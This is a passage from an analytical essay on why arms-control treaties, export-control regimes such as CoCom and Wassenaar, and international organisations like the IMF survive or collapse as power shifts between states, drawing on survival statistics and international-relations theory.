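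The American lead had widened by the time the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, so a rival catching up cannot explain why the treaty ended. A treaty that restrains both sides is also at risk when the stronger one decides it no longer needs the other's restraint. The withdrawal did the United States little immediate harm. Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect and would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it still signed a new agreement on warhead numbers in May 2002. The longer-term harm may have been greater. Vladimir Putin cited the withdrawal in 2018 when he presented several new weapons designed to get past American defences, though Russia might have developed some of them anyway.

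### After New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries extended it once, in 2021, for the five years the treaty allowed. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits.

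Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits after the treaty ended. President Trump preferred to let it lapse and seek a "better agreement" that included China, according to Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. China had an estimated 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have 1,000 by 2030, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The Chinese government refused to join any talks until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts.

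Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. If there was such an agreement, it produced no negotiations. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source as saying there was no dialogue at all on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

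Russia blames the United States for the end of New START. Its envoy in Geneva told the state news agency Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), that the United States wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", probably meaning stored warheads that it could put back on existing missiles. The United States does have many of these, but Russia had stopped cooperating with the treaty's checks three years before it expired.

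States sometimes keep observing arms limits after an agreement expires. When the SALT I Interim Agreement ran out in October 1977, both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated. They then largely observed its successor, SALT II, which the Senate never approved, until the United States deliberately exceeded its limits in 1986. Unlike in 1977, the two sides are not negotiating in 2026, and without inspections or data exchanges each has to estimate from satellites and other intelligence how many warheads the other's missiles carry.

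Unlike the naval treaty, New START set equal limits for two roughly equal members. The shift that troubled the American government came from China, which was outside the treaty. But China's total was still less than half of what either member could deploy, so the United States could probably have kept the limits for another year at little risk while it looked for something better.

### Holding back a rival's technology

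Export controls require agreement only among the suppliers, so nobody has to persuade the rival to accept a smaller share. The longest-lived example is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies ran from 1949 to 1994 to keep military technology from communist countries. It had no treaty, but officials met in Paris, kept lists of restricted goods and considered requests for exceptions, which any member could veto.

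At first the committee depended heavily on American aid to enforce its rules. Under a 1951 law, countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc could lose that aid. As Western Europe recovered, its governments demanded shorter lists of restricted goods, and the members cut the lists in 1954 and 1958. In 1957 Britain, on its own, dropped the stricter rules that applied to China. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months.

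The decline in American influence over the allies only partly explains why CoCom weakened. Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), puts much weight on how the United States behaved. In the 1970s the United States asked for many exceptions for its own exporters while urging other members to be strict, and discipline suffered.

### Did CoCom slow Soviet computing?

The Soviet Union was behind in computing. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and Soviet and East European factories began producing copies in the early 1970s. The gap was larger still in personal computers. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand, while the United States had tens of millions.

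A 1985 American intelligence report estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, mostly because the Soviet Union had bought or stolen so much Western technology. If these figures are right, export controls failed to stop a great deal of it, though a lead of four to six years was still useful in a field that changed so fast. The agencies behind the report wanted stricter controls, which gave them a reason to emphasise these failures.

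It is much harder to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Soviet factories had weak incentives to adopt new products, and their chips were often unreliable. Copying IBM also tied Soviet engineers to designs that were already several years old. The CIA found in 1969 that Soviet industry also lagged in branches that export controls hardly touched. A large part of the gap in computers would therefore have existed without CoCom. Controls probably hurt most in chipmaking machinery, because stolen samples alone were of little use. They could plausibly have caused a delay of a few years there, but no one can separate it cleanly from the effects of central planning.

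A better estimate of the costs comes from *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), in which a panel of the American National Academies calculated that national-security export controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Most of the loss was in sales to friendly countries, where buyers turned to suppliers with less paperwork. The estimate covers all such American controls, many of them stricter than CoCom's, so it overstates the cost of CoCom itself.

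### One sale and its consequences

The sale of propeller-milling machines by Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, shows how CoCom depended on its members to enforce its export controls. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model that needed no special permission. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984. CoCom had no investigators and learned of the sale only because an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it in 1985. Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

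When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Congress banned imports from the two offending companies for three years. The threat to Toshiba's American sales led Japan to tighten its export law, which CoCom's rules had not been able to achieve.

The military damage is disputed. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. An American spy ring led by the naval officer John Walker had told the Soviets how easily the US Navy could track their submarines, which gave Soviet designers a strong reason to reduce the noise. The machines may have helped them produce better propellers in quantity, but claims that a single sale eliminated the American advantage are exaggerated.

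### Weaker successors

CoCom closed in March 1994 because the Soviet Union, its target, no longer existed and Western governments wanted Russia as a partner. In 1996, thirty-three countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It now has 42 members and publishes lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not directed at any named country, and no member can veto another's sales. If one government refuses to export a dual-use item, another may still sell it and need only report the sale afterwards. The arrangement's control lists are valuable because many countries copy them into their own laws. But changing the lists requires every member's agreement, so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to block controls aimed partly at itself. The United States and its allies have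 responded with matching national controls on items such as quantum computers, and controls on AI chips have also developed outside the arrangement.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is older and narrower. The seven largest Western economies announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it works through its members' own export laws. Members agree to refuse nearly all sales of missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and to be careful about selling parts. The regime helped stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi money, but it did not stop North Korea, which built missiles from Soviet designs and sold them to Iran and Pakistan.

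The Missile Technology Control Regime's 1987 rule on unmanned aircraft was written with cruise missiles in mind. Thirty years later it discouraged American companies from selling large reconnaissance and attack drones, while China, which is not a member, sold similar ones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, the regime's leading member, proposed relaxing the rule for slower drones but could not get every member to agree. The regime survived, but in July 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the looser version on its own.

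### Shifting power or rigid rules?

| Agreement | Time in force | What had changed by the end | Could members change the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 13 years | Japan's aims, more than its industrial strength | Yes, if all agreed; they adjusted the system in 1930 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | The Soviet Union had MIRVs | Yes, and both sides meant to replace it |
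| ABM Treaty | Almost 30 years | The American lead had grown | Yes, if both agreed; Russia refused |
| New START | 15 years | China was building up, and Russia was at war in Ukraine | One extension, already used |
| CoCom | 44 years | The Soviet Union had collapsed | Yes, and members often revised the lists |

Only SALT I clearly lost its value because a rival caught up in the technology. "Power shifted" explains every case only if it also covers a widening lead, a rising outsider and a new faction in Tokyo, and changes like these happen in most fifteen-year periods, including those in which agreements last.

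The complaint that the rules were too rigid is also only partly right. The naval and missile-defence treaties both had amendment procedures, but in 1936 and 2001 no amendment existed that both sides preferred to having no treaty. Intelsat could pay Comsat for the ownership it gave up, but no payment could have compensated the United States for accepting a Japanese fleet as large as its own. Each side cares about its strength relative to the other's, so a formula that automatically raised the weaker side's share would have made the stronger side less willing to sign.

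The best chance for better rules was in SALT I. The United States could have offered a real ban on MIRVs in 1969 or 1970, when that would have meant giving up a lead its own officials expected to be temporary. By 1974, in Kieninger's account, it had nothing left to offer the Soviet Union in exchange for a ban.

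## How often do international organisations and norms survive?

Intelsat lasted 37 years as an intergovernmental body and CoCom lasted 44, but two cases are too few to tell whether that is long or short for an international organisation. A fair comparison has to include the hundreds of organisations that few people remember. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations that states created between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ended by 2015.

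| How the organisation ended | Number | Share of the 218 |
|---|---|---|
| Another organisation replaced it | 61 | 28% |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | 27% |
| Members stopped using it | 48 | 22% |
| It merged with or joined another organisation | 40 | 18% |
| Its treaty expired | 4 | 2% |
| Unknown | 6 | 3% |

(The published categories add up to 217, so one organisation is missing from them.)

In almost half of these cases, another organisation took over at least some of the work. If survival means that the work continued, the share of the 561 that ended must be well below 39 per cent. Counting every replacement and merger as survival would lower it to about 21 per cent, but that would be too generous because every replacement in her data involved a deep change.

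### From a share to a yearly risk

The 39 per cent figure understates a new organisation's chance of ending, because many of the 561 were still young in 2015 and some of them will end later. The average age at which organisations ended, 23 years, also understates how long they last, because it leaves out those still operating. Of the 24 founded before 1900, which have had the most time to fail, 13 had ended by 2015.

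A better measure is the hazard, the risk that an organisation still operating will end in the coming year. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the share still operating after *t* years is e^(−*ht*).

| Yearly hazard | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 37% | 14% |
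| 3% | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |

Suppose states create ten organisations a year for fifty years, and each faces a 2 per cent annual hazard of ending. After fifty years, about 37 per cent of the 500 will have ended, which is close to the real figure, but each organisation has a 63 per cent chance of ending within its own first fifty years.

The risk that an international organisation will end has varied widely by decade. About 29 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s (roughly 3.4 per cent a year), 5 per cent in the 1980s (roughly 0.5 per cent a year) and 18 per cent in the 1990s (roughly 2 per cent a year). The risk also falls as an organisation ages, levelling off at about fifty years, so assuming a constant rate overestimates new organisations' chances of survival and underestimates those of old ones.

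Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, estimated a median life of about 65 years from a sample of 150 international organisations, using a method that allows for those still operating. A constant 1.1 per cent chance of ending each year would produce the same median. They drew most of the sample at random within each field and region but added six prominent organisations, including the United Nations and NATO, so the median may be slightly too high.

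### Wars, depressions and shifts in power

International organisations end in clusters. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) compared calmer periods with those when the relative power of the major states changed quickly. It also counted the Great Depression and the decolonisation of Africa as shocks.

| Period | Conditions | Organisations that ended | Share ending, per decade |
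|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | First World War and aftermath | 16 | 35% |
| 1924–1928 | Calm | 0 | 0% |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 15 | 22% |
| 1939–1949 | Second World War and aftermath | 19 | 27% |
| 1950–1955 | Calm | 11 | 19% |
| 1956–1967 | Decolonisation | 22 | 19% |
| 1968–1978 | Calm | 16 | 8% |
| 1979–1988 | Calm | 15 | 6% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 48 | 18% |
| 1999–2016 | Calm | 33 | 6% |

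The early 1950s are an exception, when organisations ended at as high a rate as in the decolonisation years that followed. Otherwise the pattern is clear, but it does not isolate the effect of a shift in power, because a world war also stops delegates from travelling and cuts off funds. The 1990s are better evidence, because power shifted sharply without a world war and organisations ended at about three times the rate of the previous decade. But that shift was the collapse of a superpower, which is far more drastic than a rival catching up.

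New organisations were the most likely to end. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 per cent of those less than ten years old ended, compared with 15 per cent in the calm period from 1968 to 1978. This is a problem for anyone who wants to found an institution shortly before an expected upheaval.

Geography could also decide whether an organisation survived. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the commissions that governed shipping on several European rivers. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, while the Rhine commission, which dates from 1815, still operates. After the Second World War the Western Allies controlled the Rhine and wanted to keep its commission. The Soviet Union controlled most of the Danube and replaced the old European commission there with one that excluded the Western powers.

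An organisation can survive a powerful opponent's attempt to close it. Seven countries founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's war reparations, which ended two years later. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, with strong American support, called for the bank's liquidation because it had helped Germany during the war. European central bankers defended it, and in 1948 it agreed to hand over looted gold. The bank also had its own income and a second task, helping central banks cooperate, which it still does.

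### Technical work and large memberships

Technical and scientific organisations last longest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that their risk of ending at any given time is about 40 per cent lower than that of economic organisations, after controlling for other recorded features. Security organisations end at more than twice the rate of technical ones, and at almost four times the rate if replacements and mergers do not count as endings. When a technical body closes, its members usually still want the service it provided, whereas members of a defunct alliance may no longer face the enemy it was formed against.

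Of the 47 international organisations that existed when the First World War began in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929. These included both of the two security organisations and six of the ten economic ones, but only two of the nineteen technical ones. During the Depression, by contrast, technical organisations ended at a slightly higher rate than others, possibly because members stopped paying for them.

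She also reports that European organisations were seven times as likely to end as global ones, which is probably misleading. Her model treats region and membership rules as separate influences, although regional organisations usually restrict membership and global ones usually do not. It also estimates that restricted membership made organisations much less likely to end, which offsets the regional effect. The simple shares are a better guide. Forty-one per cent of regional organisations had ended, compared with 28 per cent of global ones.

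Most surprisingly, each additional member in her data goes with a hazard of death about 3 per cent lower, although theorists had long argued that small groups of similar states cooperate most easily. She suggests that a large and varied membership spreads risk. A regional slump might destroy a regional trade agreement, but a global trade body would still have members who needed it. Narrow groups such as the Union of Banana Exporting Countries, which lasted from 1974 to 1996, lack this protection.

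However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted members when an organisation ended or, for survivors, in 2015, and an organisation that lasts longer has more time to recruit. Debre and Dijkstra counted members every year and found no significant effect. In a companion study, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni avoided the problem by counting members at the start of each period. The organisations that ended between 1939 and 1949 had an average of 20 members at the start of that period, and the survivors had 23. For 1968 to 1978 the averages were 8 and 28, and no organisation with more than 20 members ended. A large membership therefore seems to help, but it offered little protection in the Second World War.

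### Does a large staff keep an organisation alive?

Debre and Dijkstra's sample contained 89 organisations still operating in 2014, 16 that another body had replaced, 9 that had merged into an existing one, and 36 that had ended without either. Of the features they tested, only staff size clearly predicted an ending without a successor. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had an 89 per cent lower hazard of ending this way in the main model, which starts in 1945, and a 77 per cent lower hazard in one that starts in 1815. Only four organisations with a large staff had ended this way: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council (Comecon) and a computing body called the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

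The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if they found no sign of a large staff in the literature, so an obscure organisation could count as small because nobody had recorded its staff. Governments also hire more people for organisations they already value, as Debre and Dijkstra partly acknowledge.

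Withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates made no detectable difference to survival, although flexible treaties were expected to help. This fits the naval and missile-defence treaties, which ended despite having amendment procedures. Organisations that used majority voting ended more often in their early years than those that required consensus, but less often after about a decade. The study had only 36 endings to analyse, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from flexibility.

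Organisations with stronger powers, such as the ability to settle disputes, were about 80 per cent less likely to be replaced at any given time. Replacement was more likely when members disagreed more, as measured by their votes in the United Nations.

Debre and Dijkstra conclude that institutional features matter much more for survival than external pressure. Neither wars between an organisation's members nor the distribution of power among them had a significant effect in their models. These tests do not compare turbulent decades with calm ones, so the conclusion may not contradict the evidence on shocks. Debre and Dijkstra attribute three of the four endings of large organisations to major upheavals: German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. A large staff may help an organisation survive ordinary trouble but not an upheaval on that scale.

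### How often does a successor take over?

Even after a major organisation closes, its work usually continues somewhere. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 that had ended, out of about 150 with a large membership, strong powers or at least 50 staff. They gave each up to three points for legal and institutional continuity, which covered its functions, structure and legal documents, and up to three more for continuity of its property, staff and other assets. By this measure, other bodies fully replaced nine and partly replaced twelve, while five disappeared entirely.

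An organisation that is partly replaced may have only a loose connection to its successor. The International Institute of Agriculture, founded in Rome in 1905, stopped work around 1939. Its sponsor was Fascist Italy, so the Allies ignored it when they created the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO later received the institute's library and archives, and moved to Rome in 1951, although two-thirds of the FAO's staff refused to go. Governments still wanted international cooperation on farming, but for several years no organisation in Rome provided it.

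The figure of 21 successors in 26 cases should not be applied to small organisations, because their closure leaves less of a gap to fill. The figure also depends on judgement, and the two main datasets differ on what happened next for a fifth of the organisations that ended. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset codes the League of Nations as having ended without a successor, yet her article uses the League as an example of replacement. Intelsat scores highly for continuity on Dijkstra and colleagues' scale, although no intergovernmental body now runs its satellites.

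### Inactive organisations and members that leave

Organisations can also fail without closing. Gray studied economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classified roughly half as active, nearly two-fifths as "zombies", which were still open but achieved little, and a tenth as dead. This suggests that, at least in economics, the number of organisations still open greatly overstates the number doing useful work. Gray's share of dead organisations is lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's partly because she studied a shorter and more peaceful period.

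Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their staff could act independently and if they could attract good people. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used how attractive the host city was to job candidates. Her findings support Debre and Dijkstra's emphasis on staff, but attractive cities are often in rich, stable countries, and being there may keep an organisation active for other reasons.

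Withdrawals are less dangerous to international organisations than they look. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found only about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, though one state's exit made others more likely. They later found that organisations seemed to benefit when economically powerful states left, but this may not apply to every regional hegemon. A country that leaves to force reforms may come back, whereas Germany left the international river commissions in 1936 because it wanted control of its rivers, not reform of the commissions.

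### The missing technology lead

None of these studies records whether an organisation's founder led in the relevant technology, or when it lost that lead. The study of shocks and Debre and Dijkstra both use the usual index of national power, which combines military spending and personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, and total and urban population, so the United States could have lost its entire lead in satellites without any change in the index.

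The studies also cover only formal organisations, so they leave out many of the agreements that matter most for strategic technologies. The IAEA, the ITU and Intelsat count as formal organisations, but SALT I, New START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not. If agreements without an organisation are easier to abandon, the survival rates overstate how often arms control agreements last.

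The closest evidence on how a founder's decline affects an organisation comes from the five major organisations that disappeared entirely. Dijkstra and colleagues note that these disappearances often coincided with the weakening of a patron state, as when the Warsaw Pact and Comecon closed along with the Soviet bloc. But they started from organisations that had ended. Estimating the risk from a patron's decline would also require counting the patrons that weakened while their organisations survived, which nobody seems to have done.

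### Why do norms disappear?

Norms have no known survival rate, because nobody has a complete list of them or an agreed way to date when they begin and end. Researchers have instead compared small numbers of cases. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2011), argue that a norm starts to collapse when states break it openly and go unpunished, which encourages others to do the same. In their account, collapse is faster when circumstances are changing quickly, and a competing norm is more likely to replace the old one gradually when circumstances are stable.

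Open disagreement does not always mean a norm is weakening. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2020) separates disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it should exist. Arguing about how a norm applies can even strengthen it by clarifying its meaning. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria denied responsibility and Russia blamed the rebels, but neither defended the use of chemical weapons. Japan challenged the ban on commercial whaling more directly in 2019, when it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed the practice.

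*Norms under Challenge* (2019) proposes four signs that a norm is robust: states endorse it in public, object when others break it, follow it themselves, and build it into their own laws and procedures. A norm can show some of these signs without the others. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. Many governments condemned the attacks, so the norm still had public support even though it had failed to restrain Syria.

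The rule against sinking merchant ships without warning remained law during the Second World War, but compliance with it quickly collapsed. The 1930 London Naval Treaty required submarines to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The treaty's limits on fleets expired in 1936, but the submarine rule had no end date, and Germany accepted it that year. Within months of the war's start in 1939, Germany was sinking ships without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

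In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way. The rule had suited countries with large surface fleets, above all Britain, which had earlier tried to have submarines banned altogether. A weaker navy that obeyed it would lose much of the value of its submarines, which were its best weapon. Once the war began, even the stronger navies saw little reason to comply.

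## Why do some institutions survive a shift in power?

Survival statistics show which organisations tend to last but do not explain why a rising state would tolerate rules it did not write. Political scientists have argued about this since the early 1970s, when the United States broke the main rule of the monetary system it had founded. The rule never came back, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which administered it, still operates.

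### Theories that tie rules to power

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that an open world economy needs a stabiliser. In a crisis, some country has to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending abroad and rescue banks in a panic. Every country benefits from this whether or not it helps to pay, so each is tempted to leave the job to others. Only a very large country gains enough to do it alone. In his account, by 1929 Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could have but was unwilling.

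The theory of hegemonic stability, in its simplest form, predicts that international rules will decay as the country that founded them declines. Suppose that stabilising the world economy costs 10 and brings benefits of 40, which countries share in proportion to their size. A leader with 40 per cent of the world economy gains 16, so it will pay the whole cost if no one else contributes. If its share falls to 20 per cent, it gains only 8 and stops paying. But two countries with 20 per cent each would together gain 16, so they could share the cost. The political scientist Duncan Snidal made an objection of this kind in 1985. The prediction therefore also depends on the premise that a few large states cannot cooperate well enough to replace a single leader.

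Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) focuses more on the rival. A dominant state sets rules that favour it. Over time the cost of defending its position grows, while its technology and methods spread to other countries. The rules stay the same as power shifts, and a rising state will try to change them once it expects the gains to outweigh the losses. In Gilpin's reading of history, a major war has usually decided the outcome.

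John Mearsheimer argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions only reflect power. He starts from the premise that no authority can protect states from one another. Each state therefore worries that a bargain will leave its rivals relatively stronger, and great powers keep only the rules that suit their position.

### Theories of how rules outlast power

In *After Hegemony* (1984), a reply to hegemonic stability theory, Robert Keohane argues that states often miss deals that would benefit them all, because each negotiation takes time, nobody can be sure who is cheating, and no court will enforce the result. Regular meetings and shared monitoring reduce these problems, and continue to do so regardless of who set them up. They are also hard to replace. Debre and Dijkstra quote Keohane as writing that the "high costs of regime-building help existing regimes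 to persist". States may therefore keep an institution they could no longer create, but only if they still have some interest in common, which Keohane assumes they do.

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is about what a leading state should do with power it expects to lose. He studies the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victor can dominate the other states, withdraw, or offer them a bargain in which it accepts limits on its power and they accept its leadership. With the bargain, the leader gives up some immediate gains but gets an order that should still favour it when it is weaker. For this to work, weaker states must believe the leader will respect the limits (Ikenberry thinks democracies can convince them more easily), and the rules must be hard to undo.

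Historical institutionalism, a school that studies how early choices constrain later ones, explains why institutions might be hard to undo. Officials learn the procedures, companies invest on the assumption that the rules will continue, and parliaments write the rules into law. Leaving then becomes harder every year, even if nobody would choose the same rules again. Paul Pierson, one of the school's main writers, argued in 1996 that this had made leaving the European Union "virtually unthinkable". Britain voted to leave twenty years later and took three and a half years to get out, so Pierson was right about the difficulty, but it did not prevent the exit.

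A state deciding whether to leave an organisation should consider the cost of rebuilding what its headquarters does. People often call this a sunk cost, which is slightly misleading, because money already spent on a headquarters is gone whether the state stays or leaves and should not affect the decision. Debre and Dijkstra point out that the cost of rebuilding protects an organisation only while its members still want the work done. Members of the Warsaw Pact no longer did, so they had nothing to replace.

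### When does a member stay?

A simple condition makes the theories easier to compare. A member stays if *B* ≥ *O* − *C*, where *B* is its benefit inside the institution, *O* is the value of its outside option, and *C* is the cost of leaving. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation of a rising state | Benefit inside (*B*) | Outside option (*O*) | Cost of leaving (*C*) | *O* − *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
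| At first | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Stays |
| It grows, and its outside option improves | 10 | 16 | 5 | 11 | Leaves |
| Members reform the rules in its favour | 11 | 16 | 5 | 11 | Just stays |
| A rival organisation makes leaving cheaper | 11 | 16 | 3 | 13 | Leaves |

At the start, the state would do better outside, but not by enough to make up for the losses from leaving. An unfair institution can therefore last a long time. Once the outside option reaches 16, the other members must raise the state's benefit to at least 11 to keep the state in.

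That reform requires a concession from the leader. Suppose the leader gets 20 from the institution while the rising state is a member, and 17 if it leaves. The leader should then be willing to give up as much as 3. If the rising state would lose 5 in the process of leaving, this concession is enough to keep it in until its outside option reaches 18. At 19 the rising state needs a concession of 4, which is more than its membership is worth to the leader, so no reform can satisfy both. Something like this happened with the Washington Naval Treaty.

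The theories disagree mainly about which of three quantities changes over time: a state's benefit from the institution, its outside option, or its cost of leaving. Kindleberger expects everyone's benefit to fall when the leader stops paying, while Keohane thinks the benefit stays high without the leader. Ikenberry argues that a generous leader makes the benefit high for other states from the start. Gilpin expects the rising state's outside option to improve, and Pierson expects the cost of leaving to rise as the institution ages. Mearsheimer would object to measuring benefits in absolute terms, because he thinks a benefit of 10 is worth little to a state whose rival gets 15.

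The condition helps organise an argument but cannot predict much, because nobody can measure its terms in advance. It also risks circular reasoning, since whenever a state stays, one can say afterwards that it had too much to lose by leaving. And it covers only staying or leaving, although members can also stay and obstruct, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization (WTO), or stay and build other institutions as well, as China has done in development finance.

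### The IMF loses its main rule

The monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 fixed other currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. A government could change its exchange rate only with the IMF's approval, and only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". The IMF also lent reserves to governments struggling to hold their rate.

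By the late 1960s the United States was finding it hard to keep its promise to exchange dollars for gold. Its gold reserves fell from about $24 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion in 1971, far less than the dollars that foreign governments held. Ghosh (2021), in *From the History Books*, blames American spending on the Vietnam War and social programmes, together with the reluctance of Germany and Japan to let their currencies rise. On 15 August 1971 President Nixon suspended the exchange. The officials who planned this did not intend or expect to end fixed rates, according to *The end of Bretton Woods*, a working paper on the decision. Governments tried to agree on new rates, but by March 1973 another crisis had forced the major currencies to float.

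From 1972 to 1974, a committee of twenty countries discussed a reformed monetary system at the IMF. Chatham House's *Policymakers can learn from Nixon's 'dollar shock'* (2021) describes how members never carried out many of the proposals, and how the main oversight of currencies passed after 1976 to the finance ministers of the G7, a small group of rich countries. This supports Snidal's objection to hegemonic stability theory, since a few large states took over some of the leader's work. The IMF also lost part of its role to the G7, which has no treaty or permanent staff.

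The Fund's new rules, which members agreed in Jamaica in 1976, let each country choose how to manage its currency and gave the IMF the job of watching for manipulation. Its lending grew more important as it became the main emergency lender to indebted developing countries in the 1980s, to former communist countries in the 1990s and to parts of the euro area after 2010. In November 2025 it had 21 active programmes worth $115 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Its membership had grown from 30 countries to 191.

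Whether this counts as survival depends on whether one means the system of fixed exchange rates or the organisation that oversaw it. The system ended soon after its founder found it too expensive, as hegemonic stability theory would predict. The IMF still lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, but it no longer oversees the fixed rates that this lending was meant to support. On balance, the IMF seems to have lasted under renegotiated rules. *The Death of Major International Organizations* describes two ways an organisation can outlive its purpose: governments reuse its expertise for something else, or its staff look for new tasks. Both seem to have happened at the IMF, since governments needed somebody to manage debt crises and the Fund had the economists and the money.

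### A smaller share and the same veto

The United States had a third of the votes in the early IMF, according to an official IMF history. It now has 16.49 per cent, but it can still block the most important decisions. These originally needed 80 per cent of the votes. When the American share was about to fall below 20 per cent, members raised the requirement for amending the Fund's treaty to 85 per cent, and the change took effect in 1978. Creating new reserves and expelling a member also need 85 per cent, according to an IMF list of special majorities.

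This is a less generous way of handling decline than Intelsat's, where Comsat gave up its veto before its share fell very far. The United States can still prevent change, but it has lost much of its ability to bring it about, because a high threshold also helps others to block decisions. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together have about 16 per cent of the votes, enough to stop an amendment.

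China has had the most reason to complain. Between 2000 and 2024 its share of world output rose from 3.6 to 17.7 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), while its votes barely changed. Boston University researchers calculated that if the IMF redistributed all its votes by its own formula, China's share would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent and the American share would fall to 13.99 per cent, too small for a veto.

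IMF members agreed to a modest shift in voting shares in 2010. According to the IMF, the change put Brazil, China, India and Russia among its ten largest shareholders, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. By then China had recruited members for its own bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened the next month. The Congressional Research Service says that China's frustration with its voting share was widely seen as one reason for the new bank. Major decisions there need 75 per cent of the votes and China holds 26.4 per cent, which gives it the same kind of veto that it dislikes the United States having at the IMF.

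China stayed in the IMF, but this is weak evidence that the 2010 reform satisfied it, because membership of the new bank gave it no reason to leave. With $3.5 trillion in reserves, China hardly needs the Fund's loans, but as a large lender to poor countries it has a strong interest in what the IMF tells those countries to do about their debts.

Reform since then has been even slower. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in the Fund's core resources (IMF, 2023). The increase was proportional, so it left every country's share unchanged. Even so, it needed approval from Congress, and Lawder and Shalal reported in April 2026 that Congress had still not given it. That month members agreed by consensus that the choice of the Fund's managing director should be open and based on merit. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection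 Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) calls this potentially transformative, and it may be, but a European has always held the job and the new wording does not oblige anyone to choose differently.

### Trade rules without an appeals court

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members. It was meant to be a temporary arrangement until a larger trade organisation took over, but the US Congress never approved that organisation, and GATT lasted until 1994. By then it had 128 members and had cut tariffs over repeated rounds of negotiations, even as Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. GATT is one of the hardest cases to explain if open trade needs a dominant founder, although the American market was still the largest on offer in every round.

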